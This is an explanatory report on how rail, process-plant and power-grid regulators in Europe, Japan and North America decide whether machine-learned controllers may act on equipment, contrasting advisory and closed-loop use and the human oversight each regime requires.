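# How Regulators of Power Grids, Railways and Process Plants Decide to Let Machine-Learned Controllers Act

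## Who approves automatic control in grids, railways and process plants

Power grids, railways and chemical plants depend on automatic control. A controller measures a quantity such as temperature, speed or voltage, compares it with a target, and moves a valve, brake or switch to reduce the difference. Conventional controllers follow rules that engineers wrote and other engineers can read. A learned controller uses a rule that a computer program derived through machine learning, either from recorded data or from trial and error in a simulator. The rule may choose the controller's actions or interpret the situation on which those actions depend.

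Before a machine-learned controller acts on real equipment, someone has to accept that it is safe enough. Often the infrastructure company, the firm that runs the grid, railway or plant, makes this decision under rules that the regulator sets. Government agencies in these industries seldom test and certify a single piece of software. The industries differ mainly in how much an outside body sees beforehand. On European railways, an authority must authorise the whole vehicle or installation. In process plants, the company must show that it manages its risks, and inspectors review this. On the North American grid, the company must meet mandatory reliability standards, and enforcement staff check whether it has.

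### Rule-based and learned control

A distillation column is a tall vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling it, and a valve lets in the steam that heats it. A conventional controller sets the valve from the error *e*, the gap between the target temperature and the measured one:

valve opening = Kp × *e* + Ki × (sum of *e* over time) + Kd × (rate of change of *e*)

Engineers tune the three constants on site. Anyone who doubts the controller can calculate by hand how the valve will respond to a series of temperatures.

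A learned controller for the same valve might take in dozens of temperatures, pressures and flows and pass them through a network with many thousands of adjustable numbers, called parameters. One way to set the parameters is reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions, usually in a simulator at first, and receives a numerical reward for good results such as steady product quality or lower steam use. It then adjusts its parameters to collect more reward. Engineers choose the reward, and training then sets the parameters, which are too numerous to check by hand as one would check three constants. The *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, 2021) describe better operation of distillation equipment as one use of AI. Three Japanese government bodies issued them as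 guidance for plant owners and their suppliers.

A program that reads railway signals from camera images usually learns from labelled examples. Developers collect images of signals, mark each one with the correct reading, and let the program adjust its parameters until its answers match the labels. The French railway safety authority, EPSF, examined this case in a discussion paper, *Artificial intelligence* (2023). EPSF reasoned that conventional software will give the expected result if its rules are complete, correctly coded and correctly executed. A learned program can have no coding errors and still misread a signal, because training left it with the wrong parameters for that image. The company therefore has to show that the training was sound as well as the code. The paper is not binding, and EPSF, which claimed no expertise in machine learning, wrote it to start a debate.

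The camera counts as a learned controller even if conventional software decides when to brake, because that software relies on the camera's reading and a misread signal can still send the train past a red light.

Voltage on a grid drifts as demand and generation change. A conventional controller might raise a transformer's setting by one step whenever the voltage stays below a limit for half a minute. A learned one could take readings from many points on the network and adjust several devices together. NERC, which sets standards for the North American grid, listed voltage control as a possible use of AI in *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, filed with the US Department of Energy in April 2024. NERC compiled the list from public material, some of it AI-generated, and called its view preliminary, so the list is weak evidence of what grid companies run.

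### What the approval rules are about

The evidence a controller needs depends first on whether it performs a control function or a safety function. A control function keeps a process running as intended in normal operation, as the steam valve does when it holds the column at temperature. A safety function prevents or limits an accident. On the same column, a separate interlock may cut off the steam when the pressure climbs too high, whatever the temperature controller is doing. Grids have the same division between voltage controllers, which hold the voltage steady, and protection equipment, which disconnects faulty lines. A learned controller can perform either kind of function. NERC suggested that AI might also adjust protection settings, which would bring learning into the equipment that limits damage. On a train with no driver, the signal-reading camera has a safety function.

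A hazard is a condition that could lead to an accident. Risk combines how often harmful accidents and incidents happen with how severe the harm is. Both definitions come from *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013*, the binding law on how European railways assess the risk of a change.

The hazard determines which of a controller's mistakes matter. EPSF worked through a simplified obstacle detector that uses a camera facing down the track to report "nothing", "person", "animal", "tree", "rock" or "smoke". The train makes an emergency stop for a person, animal, tree or rock. For smoke, it speeds up to the permitted maximum, because stopping beside a trackside fire could set the train alight. Mistaking a tree for a rock makes no difference, because the train brakes either way. But if the detector reports "nothing" when a person is on the track, or mistakes a rock for smoke, the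 train may hit the obstacle. A single accuracy figure for the whole detector would combine harmless and dangerous errors, so the safety argument needs separate figures for "nothing" and "smoke".

A safety integrity level, or SIL, is a grade from 1 to 4 for how likely a safety function must be to work under all stated conditions over a stated period. Level 4 is the strictest, and each level corresponds to a band of failure rates. SILs come from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, and the process industries have their own version in IEC 61511. Engineers set the level by working back from the accident that the function must prevent. A controller with no safety function may need no SIL.

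The company assembles its evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For the electronics in European rail signalling, the current model is BSI's *BS EN 50129:2026* (2026), the British edition of a European standard. It covers the structure and content of the safety case and the process for accepting a system. The main changes since the 2018 edition listed in its foreword include testing, software tools and cybersecurity, but not machine learning. The standard is not a law, and BSI warns users that complying with it does not shield them from legal obligations.

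Every safety case holds only within a scope of use, the conditions under which the system is allowed to operate. For the signal-reading camera, these would include a maximum speed and limits on darkness, glare, snow and fog. In EPSF's view, the safety demonstration must also guarantee that nobody uses the system outside those conditions. This matters more for a learned controller because its training data did not cover every condition.

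### Railways: authorisation of the whole vehicle or installation

On European railways the company accepts its own change, and a public authority separately authorises the vehicle or the fixed installation.

Regulation 402/2013 governs the company's part. The party that makes the change, the "proposer", is typically a train operating company or the manager of the track, though a manufacturer can also take the role. The proposer first asks whether the change affects safety. If it does, and no national rule settles the matter, the proposer decides by expert judgement whether the change is significant. It weighs six things:

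- the worst credible consequence of a failure
- the novelty of the change, for the railway sector and for the company
- its complexity
- whether the company can monitor it in service and step in
- whether the company can go back to the old system
- the combined effect of recent changes that each seemed too small to count

A company that judges a change not significant only has to keep documents justifying that judgement. A machine-learned system that reads signals on a driverless train would be hard to classify as not significant, because it is new to the railway sector and a failure could cause a collision.

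For a significant change, the company must identify the hazards and show that the risk from each is acceptable. It can follow an established code of practice, compare the system with a similar one already proven in service, or estimate the risk explicitly. EPSF noted that explicit estimation suits disruptive innovations, which have no codes of practice or similar systems to rely on, and that French rail rules had no requirements on machine learning at the time. A company that uses machine learning to read signals is therefore likely to need the hardest of the three methods, estimating how often the device will be wrong.

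An independent assessor then checks the company's work. Jovicic (2022) describes this role in guidance for the EU Agency for Railways (ERA), *Explanatory Note on the CSM Assessment Body in Regulation (EU) N°402/2013*. The assessor reports on whether the company followed the process correctly and whether the results are suitable. It does not review the company's judgement about whether a change was significant. It also does not propose remedies, because advice would compromise its independence. The company remains solely responsible for assessing and controlling the risk.

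The assessor needs accreditation or official recognition in most cases, but it may belong to the company if it had no role in designing, running or maintaining the system. Jovicic defended allowing in-house assessors because some branches of rail engineering have so few experts that competence may have to come before full independence. Machine learning may well be such a branch, since EPSF, a national authority, said it lacked expertise in the subject. Under the European Commission's definition, the company proposing the change then gives it the status of "safety acceptance" on the basis of the assessor's report.

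According to ERA's *Applications for Vehicle (type) Authorisations (VAs)*, the agency authorises vehicles that will run in more than one EU country. For a vehicle that stays in one country, the applicant can choose between ERA and the national safety authority. The authorisation covers a defined network or set of networks. The authorising body seeks reasonable assurance that the applicant and the other firms involved have met their obligations, rather than proving again that the vehicle is safe. Vehicle authorisation also requires an independent assessment of how the applicant identified its safety requirements, so the company cannot avoid an assessor by calling a change minor.

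Article 18 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/797* (2016), which is binding law, makes each country's safety authority responsible for authorising trackside signalling, energy and infrastructure. If the signalling includes the European Train Control System, the application must also contain ERA's approval that the design meets the common European specifications, as ERA's *Applications for ERTMS Trackside Approval (TAs)* explains. National law can add further steps. In Ireland, the Commission for Railway Regulation (CRR) also accepts safety cases for rolling stock and new works under the Railway Safety Act.

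None of these authorisations covers the learned component alone. EPSF said there will be no separate authorisation for equipment that contains a learning algorithm, because the authorisation covers the whole vehicle or fixed installation. For a signal-reading camera, for example, the authority assesses whether the train is safe with the camera in it.

### Process plants: the company demonstrates, inspectors review

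British workplace safety law sets objectives and lets companies choose how to meet them. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), confirms in its current statement on AI that the law applies whatever the technology. The law's central principle is that those who create a risk are best placed to control it. A company that uses AI in a way that affects health and safety must assess the risk and reduce it so far as is reasonably practicable, a test that weighs the cost and trouble of a precaution against the risk it removes. This duty is legally binding, but the statement is only HSE's interpretation of it. HSE plans to publish new guidance on AI in 2026/27.

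Sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances face a stricter regime, also binding, under *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015*. HSE enforces it jointly with the Environment Agency in England and with the national environmental regulators in Wales and Scotland. At nuclear sites, the Office for Nuclear Regulation takes HSE's place. The company, which the regulations call the "operator", must take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents and demonstrate to these authorities that it has done so. For upper-tier sites, which hold the largest quantities, the company must also submit a safety report, and it may not start building or running the site until it has the authorities' conclusions. The authorities can prohibit operation of all or part of a site. They must also run a system of inspections that does not depend on receiving a report from the company.

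Upper-tier plants have an official checkpoint before start-up, but it is poorly suited to control software. Once a site is running, the company must wait for the authorities again before any modification that changes its inventory of dangerous substances. A new valve controller on an existing column would not normally change that inventory. Other circumstances can oblige the company to revise its safety report, but usually the company's own engineers decide whether the new controller may take over the valve.

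The British regulations implement an EU law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), so plants across the EU work under much the same arrangement. In Ireland, for example, inspectors following the Health & Safety Authority's *Guidance to Inspectors on the Assessment of Safety Reports* (2017) compare each part of the report with set criteria, then accept it, ask for more information, or reject it if it is seriously deficient. They judge the site's whole approach to major accidents, and any one controller is a small part of that.

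American rules also leave the last check before start-up to the company. Under the binding federal standard summarized in *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals (§1926.64)*, from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, the employer carries out a safety review of new or modified equipment before start-up and written procedures for managing changes in technology.

Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes stated that its guidelines relax no law and that the plant owner must answer to the authorities for how it developed the AI. Interviews conducted for the guidelines suggest that the main delay is often inside the company. One plant owner would leave only non-critical facilities to AI, because nobody had assessed its reliability well enough. Another said its organisation took a long time to decide that AI was acceptable in a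 safety inspection, because it would have to justify the method to the authorities afterwards.

HSE does not approve individual AI tools, so it has had to find out what companies are using. Chambers, Anderson and colleagues (2025) gathered roughly 250 cases for the regulator in *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors*, according to Safety+Health's *British agency report looks at AI in safety and health*. Control of equipment and process plant was one of the four main areas of use. The total includes systems still in development, so it does not show how many learned controllers are in service.

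### The North American grid: mandatory standards for companies

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees the reliability of the US transmission grid. Under section 215 of the Federal Power Act, FERC certified the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a not-for-profit body, to write and enforce reliability standards for the companies that own, operate or use the high-voltage system. The standards become mandatory in the United States once FERC approves them. Six Regional Entities, each covering part of the continent, monitor compliance and help enforce the standards. NERC's area also includes Canada and the northern part of Baja California, Mexico. Its US standards do not cover local distribution networks.

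FERC, NERC and the Regional Entities supervise companies. In 2024 NERC counted more than 1,800 registered organisations, which keep records to prove that they comply with over 100 standards. NERC staff and the Regional Entities review those records in full or by sample. NERC also assesses the adequacy of the grid, analyses disturbances and recommends better practice. It does not list approving individual software tools among its own functions or those of FERC and the Regional Entities, and it describes no step at which a company would apply for such approval, though it does not explicitly say that none exists.

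A grid company that wants a learned voltage controller therefore chooses and tests it on its own authority. If the controller later lets the voltage go outside the limits in a standard, the company is in breach, whoever wrote the software. The standards regulate control-room staff more directly, requiring them to hold a certificate before they may run the system.

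## The difference between advising and acting

A grid company can connect a learned voltage controller in two ways. In advisory mode, the controller displays a recommendation, such as raising a transformer's setting by one step, and the control-room operator decides whether to carry it out. In a closed loop, the controller's output goes straight to the transformer, and the resulting voltage becomes part of the controller's next readings.

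Advisory mode looks safer because a person can refuse a recommendation. How much safer it is depends on whether that person can tell good recommendations from bad ones, and on how serious an accident a bad one could cause. Regulators draw the line between advising and acting in different places, and some relax their requirements very little for systems that only advise.

### Two types of use on French railways

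EPSF distinguished two uses of a model by whether a person systematically reviews its output before a safety decision follows from it. If nobody does, the model is directly involved in a safety action. A driverless train that reads trackside signals is the standard example. EPSF also put in this group any conventional program, already proven safe, that makes its decision using information from a learned model. In the other type of use, the model gives information to a person who then decides, as with a system that examines rails for cracks and suggests preventive maintenance.

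The two uses call for different evidence. For a model directly involved in a safety action, the company must establish a maximum probability for each wrong output that could lead to a hazard, within the stated scope of use. That figure then goes into the safety demonstration for the whole train or installation. For a model that informs a person, EPSF's minimum was a statement of the expected accuracy, which it distinguished from a guaranteed one, and of the scope of use. Its other demands mostly concern the person, who should:

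- be able to interpret each result, which may come with a confidence level
- know from training how the model works and where it fails
- have some other means of confirming or rejecting the result
- receive reminders that the system, however good, can be wrong

A learned controller advises if a person can judge its output by other means and reject it before it takes effect. Otherwise it acts, whatever its supplier calls it. A track inspector who takes an ultrasonic gauge to the spot that a crack detector flagged can do both. EPSF assumed throughout that the person has an independent way to judge the output, and the lighter evidence for advisory systems depends on that assumption.

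### Warnings that never come

EPSF saw a limit to this, because a person cannot question a warning that the model should have given but did not.

Suppose that a stretch of line develops 200 cracks in a year (the numbers here are invented). The detector flags 190 of them and also raises 60 false alarms. Inspectors visit all 250 places with a gauge and dismiss the 60 false alarms. They do nothing about the other 10 cracks, because nobody sent them there. Only the inspections that the company still carries out without the detector can find those. If a routine patrol finds nine cracks in ten, and its misses have nothing to do with the detector's, about one crack remains:

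200 cracks × 5% missed by the detector × 10% missed by the patrol = 1 crack

If the company cancels the patrol because the detector has done well, ten cracks remain undetected. Trains then run over them based only on the detector's output, so for missed cracks the detector is acting, even though a person reviews every alarm it raises.

A system can therefore be advisory for one kind of error but not another, as when a detector is advisory for false alarms but not for misses. EPSF set no separate accuracy target for missed warnings in advisory systems, but it did require companies to demonstrate an accuracy level for each output. That requirement would cover misses if "no crack" counts as an output, as "no obstacle" does in EPSF's camera example.

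### Japan's table of harm and human involvement

The Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes turned the same distinction into a table in the second edition of its guidelines, dated March 2021. The plant owner uses the table to find how strictly it must guard against a model's errors. The rows rank the harm that a wrong output could cause. The columns give three degrees of human involvement:

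- **Output applied directly.** The model's decision is final.
- **A person confirms.** The model makes a decision, and a person always verifies it before it affects the plant.
- **Information only.** The model makes no decision. It supplies information, and a person reviews it and decides.

Each cell contains either an "AI safety level" or an instruction to carry out a full SIL assessment. Level 1 corresponds to SIL 1, and levels 0.2, 0.1 and 0 are for functions that need no SIL. Conventional software below SIL 1 needs only standard quality control, but the council found no established equivalent for machine learning, so it divided that range into three levels.

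| Harm from a wrong output | Output applied directly | A person confirms | Information only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, disabling injury, many serious injuries, or direct damage of 100 million yen or more | Full SIL assessment | Full SIL assessment | Full SIL assessment |
| Other injuries that need medical attention, or direct damage of 10 million yen or more | Full SIL assessment | Full SIL assessment | 0.2 |
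| Very slight injury, or direct damage below 10 million yen | Full SIL assessment | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Very slight injury that the people at risk could easily avoid | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| No injury and insignificant damage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that helps control the steam valve on a distillation column falls in the third row if the worst result of an error is a spoiled batch worth 5 million yen. If the model only displays a predicted purity, and the control-room operator works out the valve setting from that and other readings, the level is 0.1. If the model proposes a setting and the operator confirms it, the level is 0.2. If the model moves the valve itself, the table has no level for it, and the company has to do the full assessment.

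At 0.1, developers must investigate and record the main causes of a serious loss of quality, while 0.2 requires them to analyse those risks with some engineering completeness, including the effect on the whole system, and document the result. Advisory systems do not always avoid this extra work, because the guidelines grade productivity separately and the stricter grade applies. A display must meet the 0.2 requirements, for example, if its contract makes a given accuracy mandatory.

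In a full SIL assessment, engineers work out how reliable the plant's safety-related systems need to be and how much of that reliability the model must provide. A model that needs no SIL gets level 0.2, and one that needs SIL 1 gets level 1. If the assessment calls for SIL 2 or above, the company has to change the design, because the guidelines bar models from functions at those levels.

If an error could kill someone, the company must do the full assessment in all three columns, even if a person confirms each output or the model is only one more display in the control room. The same applies if an error could cause direct damage of 100 million yen or more, even if nobody would be hurt.

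This is strict partly because the table is a screening tool. The council kept the method simple by treating every accident as highly probable, so a lethal error goes in the top row however unlikely it is. The company can use the SIL assessment to show that an error is unlikely. It can also reach a lower row if independent protection, such as a proven interlock, would prevent the injury whatever the model did. Unlike a person's confirmation, a reliable interlock can therefore reduce what a company in the top row must show about the model.

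If the equipment comes under functional safety standards such as IEC 61508, the company starts with the full assessment instead of the table, unless an earlier risk study or independent protection has already established that the plant is safe.

The table has a weakness in the case that worried EPSF. One of the council's examples is a model that searches sensor data for signs of trouble between 20 minutes and a few days ahead. The council gave it a provisional level of 0.1, reasoning that the model did not need to be as accurate if a person checked each alert before acting on it. Those checks can catch false alerts, but the council's main safety goal for this model was to miss as few real signs as possible, and a missed sign produces no alert to check. The lower level is therefore justified only if the plant's ordinary alarms and interlocks would catch what the model missed. The council assumed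 that existing systems would stay in place, so a company that later removes some of them undermines its own grading.

### Safety components in EU law

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places its strictest requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, under the European Commission's draft guidance this classification depends on the system's intended purpose, and a system can be high-risk even if a person approves its output.

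A system can fall into the class because of how it is used or because it is part of a regulated product. For grids, the use that matters most is as a "safety component" in critical infrastructure. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists the six kinds covered: critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The list does not include railways or chemical plants.

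The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a binding amendment to the AI Act, rewrote the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies in either of two ways:

- its provider, the firm that supplies it, intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property
- its failure or malfunction would endanger people's health and safety or property

The amendment also excludes systems used only for non-safety purposes such as performance optimisation, automation or convenience. But a system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component.

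Equipment that uses a learned model to disconnect faulty power lines is a safety component under the first test. A learned voltage controller is harder to classify, because its provider may sell it as a way to cut energy losses, which is performance optimisation. Whether it still counts as a safety component depends on what happens when it fails. The company can argue that the controller endangers nobody if protection equipment would disconnect the affected lines before anyone came to harm, but that argument is much weaker if a bad setting could black out a hospital. The definition doesn't specify whether to take such protection into account when judging a failure, and for many control functions that choice would determine whether they count as safety components.

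Guidance does not yet resolve this. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. The draft also takes a narrow view of infrastructure. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, it excludes systems that do not themselves perform a direct protective function and systems used purely for cybersecurity. Most voltage controllers would be excluded on that reading. But the draft dates from May 2026, two months before the amendment, and the amendment's rule on dangerous failures supports including them. A cautious grid company would follow the amendment rather than the draft.

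The EU's AI Act covers rail through its rules on regulated products. A learned signal reader can be high-risk as a safety component of such a product, but the Act's detailed requirements do not apply to it directly, because rail is among the products in Annex I, Section B, which remain under sector law. The European Union expects those sector laws to adopt matching requirements "in due course", with no date for rail. Until then, a company that wants to put a learned signal reader on a train in the EU goes through the authorisation process in rail law. Member states may also allow trials of such systems in real conditions under national frameworks, which they must first notify to the Commission.

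Chemical plants are also not on the infrastructure list, so a learned controller in one is likely to count as high-risk only as part of a regulated product, such as machinery. The 2026 amendment moved machinery into the same group as rail, but for machinery the Commission must write the AI requirements into the sector's rules so that they apply by 2 August 2028.

The amendment also postponed the main obligations. The dates now in force are:

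- **27 July 2026:** the articles through which the AI Act amends other laws, including the rail interoperability directive, began to apply.
- **2 December 2027:** the requirements for high-risk systems in listed uses, including electricity supply, begin to apply.
- **2 August 2028:** the rules for high-risk systems in regulated products begin to apply.

Before the amendment, the requirements for listed uses were due on 2 August 2026. Legislators postponed them largely because the technical standards were late. A provider that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the law. By October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing that has since been updated.

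If a provider lawfully puts a type of system on the market or into service before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply to that type only once its design changes significantly. Later units of the same type and model are also exempt until then. A learned protection device that enters service in mid-2027 could therefore remain exempt for years. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

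### Joint guidance on AI in operational technology

Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitors or controls physical processes, such as the controllers in a plant or substation. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published voluntary guidance on using AI in this technology. Most of the agencies specialise in cybersecurity, and none licenses trains, plants or grids.

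CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) states that AI such as large language models, which are trained to produce text in response to a prompt, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Its reasons are that AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions alone and can produce false information that sounds plausible.

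The second reason fits language models better than the small numerical models that might set a valve, and the phrase "AI such as" leaves the warning's scope unclear. The agencies' survey of uses shows that they did not intend a general ban on learned models in control equipment. They noted that some modern local controllers already run small pre-trained models for tasks such as balancing loads and maintaining a known safe state. Keeping equipment in a safe state is close to a safety function, so the guidance helps a company less with a small predictive model than with a chatbot.

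More generally, the agencies advised companies to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person involved, because of safety concerns and the delay AI can add. They distinguished passive systems, which make recommendations, from active ones, which influence control directly. A company can put a passive system's recommendations through its existing process for approving changes. With an active system, a problem can grow before the control-room operator notices it. The agencies therefore recommended safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, and points at which a person steps in. They also wanted every process that uses AI to be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual control.

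CISA and its partners saw risks in passive systems too. They warned that staff who rely on AI may lose the skill to run equipment by hand, and may miss critical safety information because the AI missed it, which is EPSF's missing-warning problem. They recommended training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as temperature, vibration or voltage readings, or their own senses.

### One-click approval

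Suppose the voltage controller displays "raise transformer 3 by one step" above an "accept" button, and nothing happens until the control-room operator clicks it. This is nominally advisory mode, and it resembles the middle column of the Japanese table, where a person confirms the action.

A click alone is not enough for either regulator. The Japanese column assumes both human confirmation and the use of alternative systems, and EPSF wanted the person to have other means of confirming or rejecting the result. An operator who sees only the recommendation and the button has no other way to check it. If the screen also shows the measured voltages and a conventional calculation of the step's effect, the operator can compare the recommendation with them. The company should be able to point to information on the screen that did not come from the model.

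The value of the click is also measurable:

harmful actions = wrong recommendations × share that the operator lets through

If 1 recommendation in 100 is wrong and operators stop four out of five of those, 1 recommendation in 500 leads to a wrong action. If they stop none, the rate is 1 in 100, the same as in a closed loop. People tend to accept what an automated system proposes (automation bias), so a company should not assume that its operators will stop most wrong recommendations. It can estimate the share they stop by including recommendations it knows to be wrong in a training simulator. Without that measurement, it is safer to require the same evidence for one-click approval as for a closed loop.

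### A recommendation that expires in seconds

After a power line fails, the remaining lines may overload quickly. A learned controller might propose a switching action that is useful for only ten seconds.

If the system carries out its proposed action when the operator's time to respond runs out, it is acting. The control-room operator's brief veto has some value, but the action no longer needs anyone's approval. If the proposal lapses instead, the system appears advisory, because a wrong proposal can do harm only if the operator accepts it. But an operator who needs thirty seconds to check the line loadings, and has less, can only let the proposal lapse or accept it on trust, in which case the model is in effect making the decision.

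In its paper, EPSF required anyone who uses a model during live operation to be able to judge its output critically "in a short space of time", and asked what training and independent tools this would take. It also counted an output as accurate only if it arrived in time for its use. An advisory system's output must therefore arrive early enough for a person to check it. A correct answer computed in two seconds is still too late if the operator has eight seconds left and needs thirty to check it.

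Alerts from the Japanese early-warning model must come early enough for staff to prevent an accident, and the council had in mind at least 20 to 30 minutes. Where the physics of the grid allows only seconds, a person has no time to think, so the company must choose between a closed loop, with the evidence that requires, and a conventional automatic scheme.

### A forecast that feeds an automatic program

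A dispatch program is conventional software that decides which power stations run and how much each produces, so that supply meets expected demand at low cost. If a learned model supplies the demand forecast and the program sends its instructions to the stations automatically, the forecasting team may say that its model controls nothing because it only predicts a number.

By EPSF's reasoning, the forecast belongs on the acting side. EPSF was writing about safety decisions on railways, and dispatch is mainly a control function, but in both cases a conventional program bases its decision on a learned model's output with nobody in between. Under the Japanese table, the forecast would also count as applied directly. However reliable and well tested the program is, it will dispatch too little power if the forecast is too low.

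The amount of evidence a forecast needs depends on the harm an error could cause. If reserve power stations can cover the model's largest likely error, a bad forecast mainly costs money. If several errors in the same direction could use up the reserve on a cold evening, the company may have to disconnect customers. Under the AI Act, the first situation resembles performance optimisation, while the second may fall under the rule on failures that endanger health and safety.

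Having a person approve the final output may change little. Suppose a control-room operator approves the dispatch schedule each hour, and the demand forecast behind it is 800 megawatts too low. The operator sees a list of power stations and their planned output. Nothing in it looks wrong, because the program has scheduled correctly for the demand it was given. For the approval to work as a check, the operator also needs to see the forecast, next to recent demand and a second forecast made by a different method.

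## Why grid rules keep a person in charge

North American grid practice starts from the view that the control-room operator should have the final say, a position NERC set out in a November 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations. The paper distinguished three modes of use. In decision support, the system supplies information, such as a forecast. As a co-pilot, it suggests actions to the operator. In active control, it changes something on the grid itself.

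The white paper is not a reliability standard, so a company can ignore it without breaking a rule. It is also weak evidence of what companies do. NERC's survey drew 47 responses, and even if each came from a different organisation, they would represent under 3% of the roughly 1,800 organisations on its register.

With a co-pilot, "final input" can mean that the operator approves every action. In active control it has to mean something weaker, such as the power to set limits, override the controller or switch it off, because a system that needed approval for each action would be a co-pilot.

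### Positions since the white paper

Grid organisations have mostly described AI as an aid to operators. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, presents machine learning as a source of recommendations that help operators decide faster. According to Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026), the US Department of Energy is funding tools to support operators in real time.

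The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) uses AI agents to review requests to take power stations and lines out of service. Khuhro reported in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, presented at a 2026 conference panel, that human reviewers keep final authority over those requests. Khuhro works for OATI, which built the system. At the same panel, a speaker from the Electric Power Research Institute described a future control room in which AI helps with switching and dispatch but people can still take manual control. Some in the industry see human control as temporary. An executive at the chip maker NVIDIA told Utility Dive that humans would stay in the loop "for now".

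According to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, FERC staff found AI tools increasingly embedded in protected grid networks during their 2026 cybersecurity audits. The staff applied CIP-004-7 to these tools, a binding standard that governs who or what may access control systems and sensitive information about them. The standard does not settle whether a learned model may operate those systems.

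European law is firmer, and once the AI Act's high-risk requirements take effect, Article 14 will require that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it. The oversight has to suit the risk, the setting and how autonomous the system is, so the Act does not require a person to approve every action.

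### What operator certification requires

The binding North American standards are written on the assumption that a person is in charge, but they do not require a person to approve each action. PER-003, the certification standard, requires grid organisations to fill their real-time operating positions with certified system operators. NERC's glossary defines a system operator as an individual at a control centre who operates the grid or directs its operation. Software cannot hold the certificate, so a company could not leave its control room unstaffed.

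A second standard, PER-005, covers training and requires each organisation to list the tasks that affect the reliability of its part of the grid and check that its staff can perform them. Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021) drew up a generic list of such tasks for Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government research laboratory, in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*. One of the tasks is keeping supply and demand in balance.

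A conventional program already does most of that balancing. The certified operator supervises it and steps in when something goes wrong, but does not approve each adjustment. The certification rules would not prevent a learned controller from working under the same kind of supervision.

### Automatic actions that grids already accept

Grids rely on several kinds of equipment that act without human approval. A protective relay, for example, measures current and voltage on a line and opens a circuit breaker when it detects a fault. It typically does this within a fraction of a second, and a person would be too slow to do the same job.

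Automatic generation control is the program that does the balancing. Every few seconds it calculates how far an area's generation is from where it should be, using a formula that, apart from a small correction for meter errors, is:

area control error = (actual exports − scheduled exports) − 10 × B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

B is a negative number that sets how many megawatts the area should contribute for each tenth of a hertz of frequency error. Suppose B is −100, the area is exporting 50 megawatts less than scheduled, and the frequency is 59.98 hertz instead of 60. The error, which anyone with the readings can calculate, is −50 − 20 = −70 megawatts, so the program signals the power stations to produce about 70 megawatts more.

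A remedial action scheme is a pre-planned automatic response to particular grid conditions. In one of NERC's examples, two lines connect a group of power stations to a city, and neither line can carry the full output alone. The scheme monitors both lines and, if either goes out of service, disconnects some generators or reduces their output before the remaining line overloads.

Nobody approves these actions as they happen. Engineers chose the trigger and the response in advance, and other engineers checked them. That is still human control, but it depends on knowing beforehand what the equipment will do.

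The need for such fast responses is growing. In May 2026, NERC issued an alert about computational loads, which are large computing facilities that draw power from the grid. According to the *CMEP Monthly Update Letter May 2026* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, one of the six Regional Entities, NERC had seen such loads drop off suddenly and cause large oscillations. These events develop in seconds and leave little or no room for a real-time response.

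### How a remedial action scheme gets approved

A grid company cannot decide alone on remedial action schemes. The binding standard is NERC's PRC-012-2, *Remedial Action Schemes*. Henneberg and Erwin report in *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes* that its predecessor left so much for regional bodies to complete that FERC called it "fill in the blank" and ruled it unenforceable. FERC approved the replacement in *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard* (2017).

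| What has to happen | Who does it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Submit the design, studies, logic and test procedure | Owner of the scheme | Before a new or functionally modified scheme enters service |
| Review the scheme and give written feedback | Reliability coordinator | Within four months, or on an agreed schedule |
| Resolve every reliability issue and obtain approval | Owner | Before the scheme enters service |
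| Check that the scheme still works and does not clash with other equipment | Planning coordinator | At least every five years |
| Analyse how the scheme performed | Owner | Within 120 days of its operating, or failing to operate when expected, or on an agreed schedule |
| Submit a plan to correct a deficiency | Owner | Within six months of giving or receiving notice of the deficiency, or of finding it in a test |
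| Test the scheme's functions | Owner | At least every six years, or every twelve for a limited-impact scheme |

The reliability coordinator is an organisation that watches over the grid across a wide area, as CAISO does for much of the western United States. It is not a government regulator. NERC gave it the job because it has the widest view of the grid and is unlikely to have a stake in any one scheme. Companies that skip these steps can face penalties.

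Two tests in the review concern failure. If a single component malfunctions and makes the scheme operate when it should not, the grid must stay stable, equipment must stay within its ratings and voltages within their limits, and the mistake must not set off a cascade, in which one outage causes the next. If the scheme is needed when one of its components has failed, the grid must still perform as well as the planning standards require.

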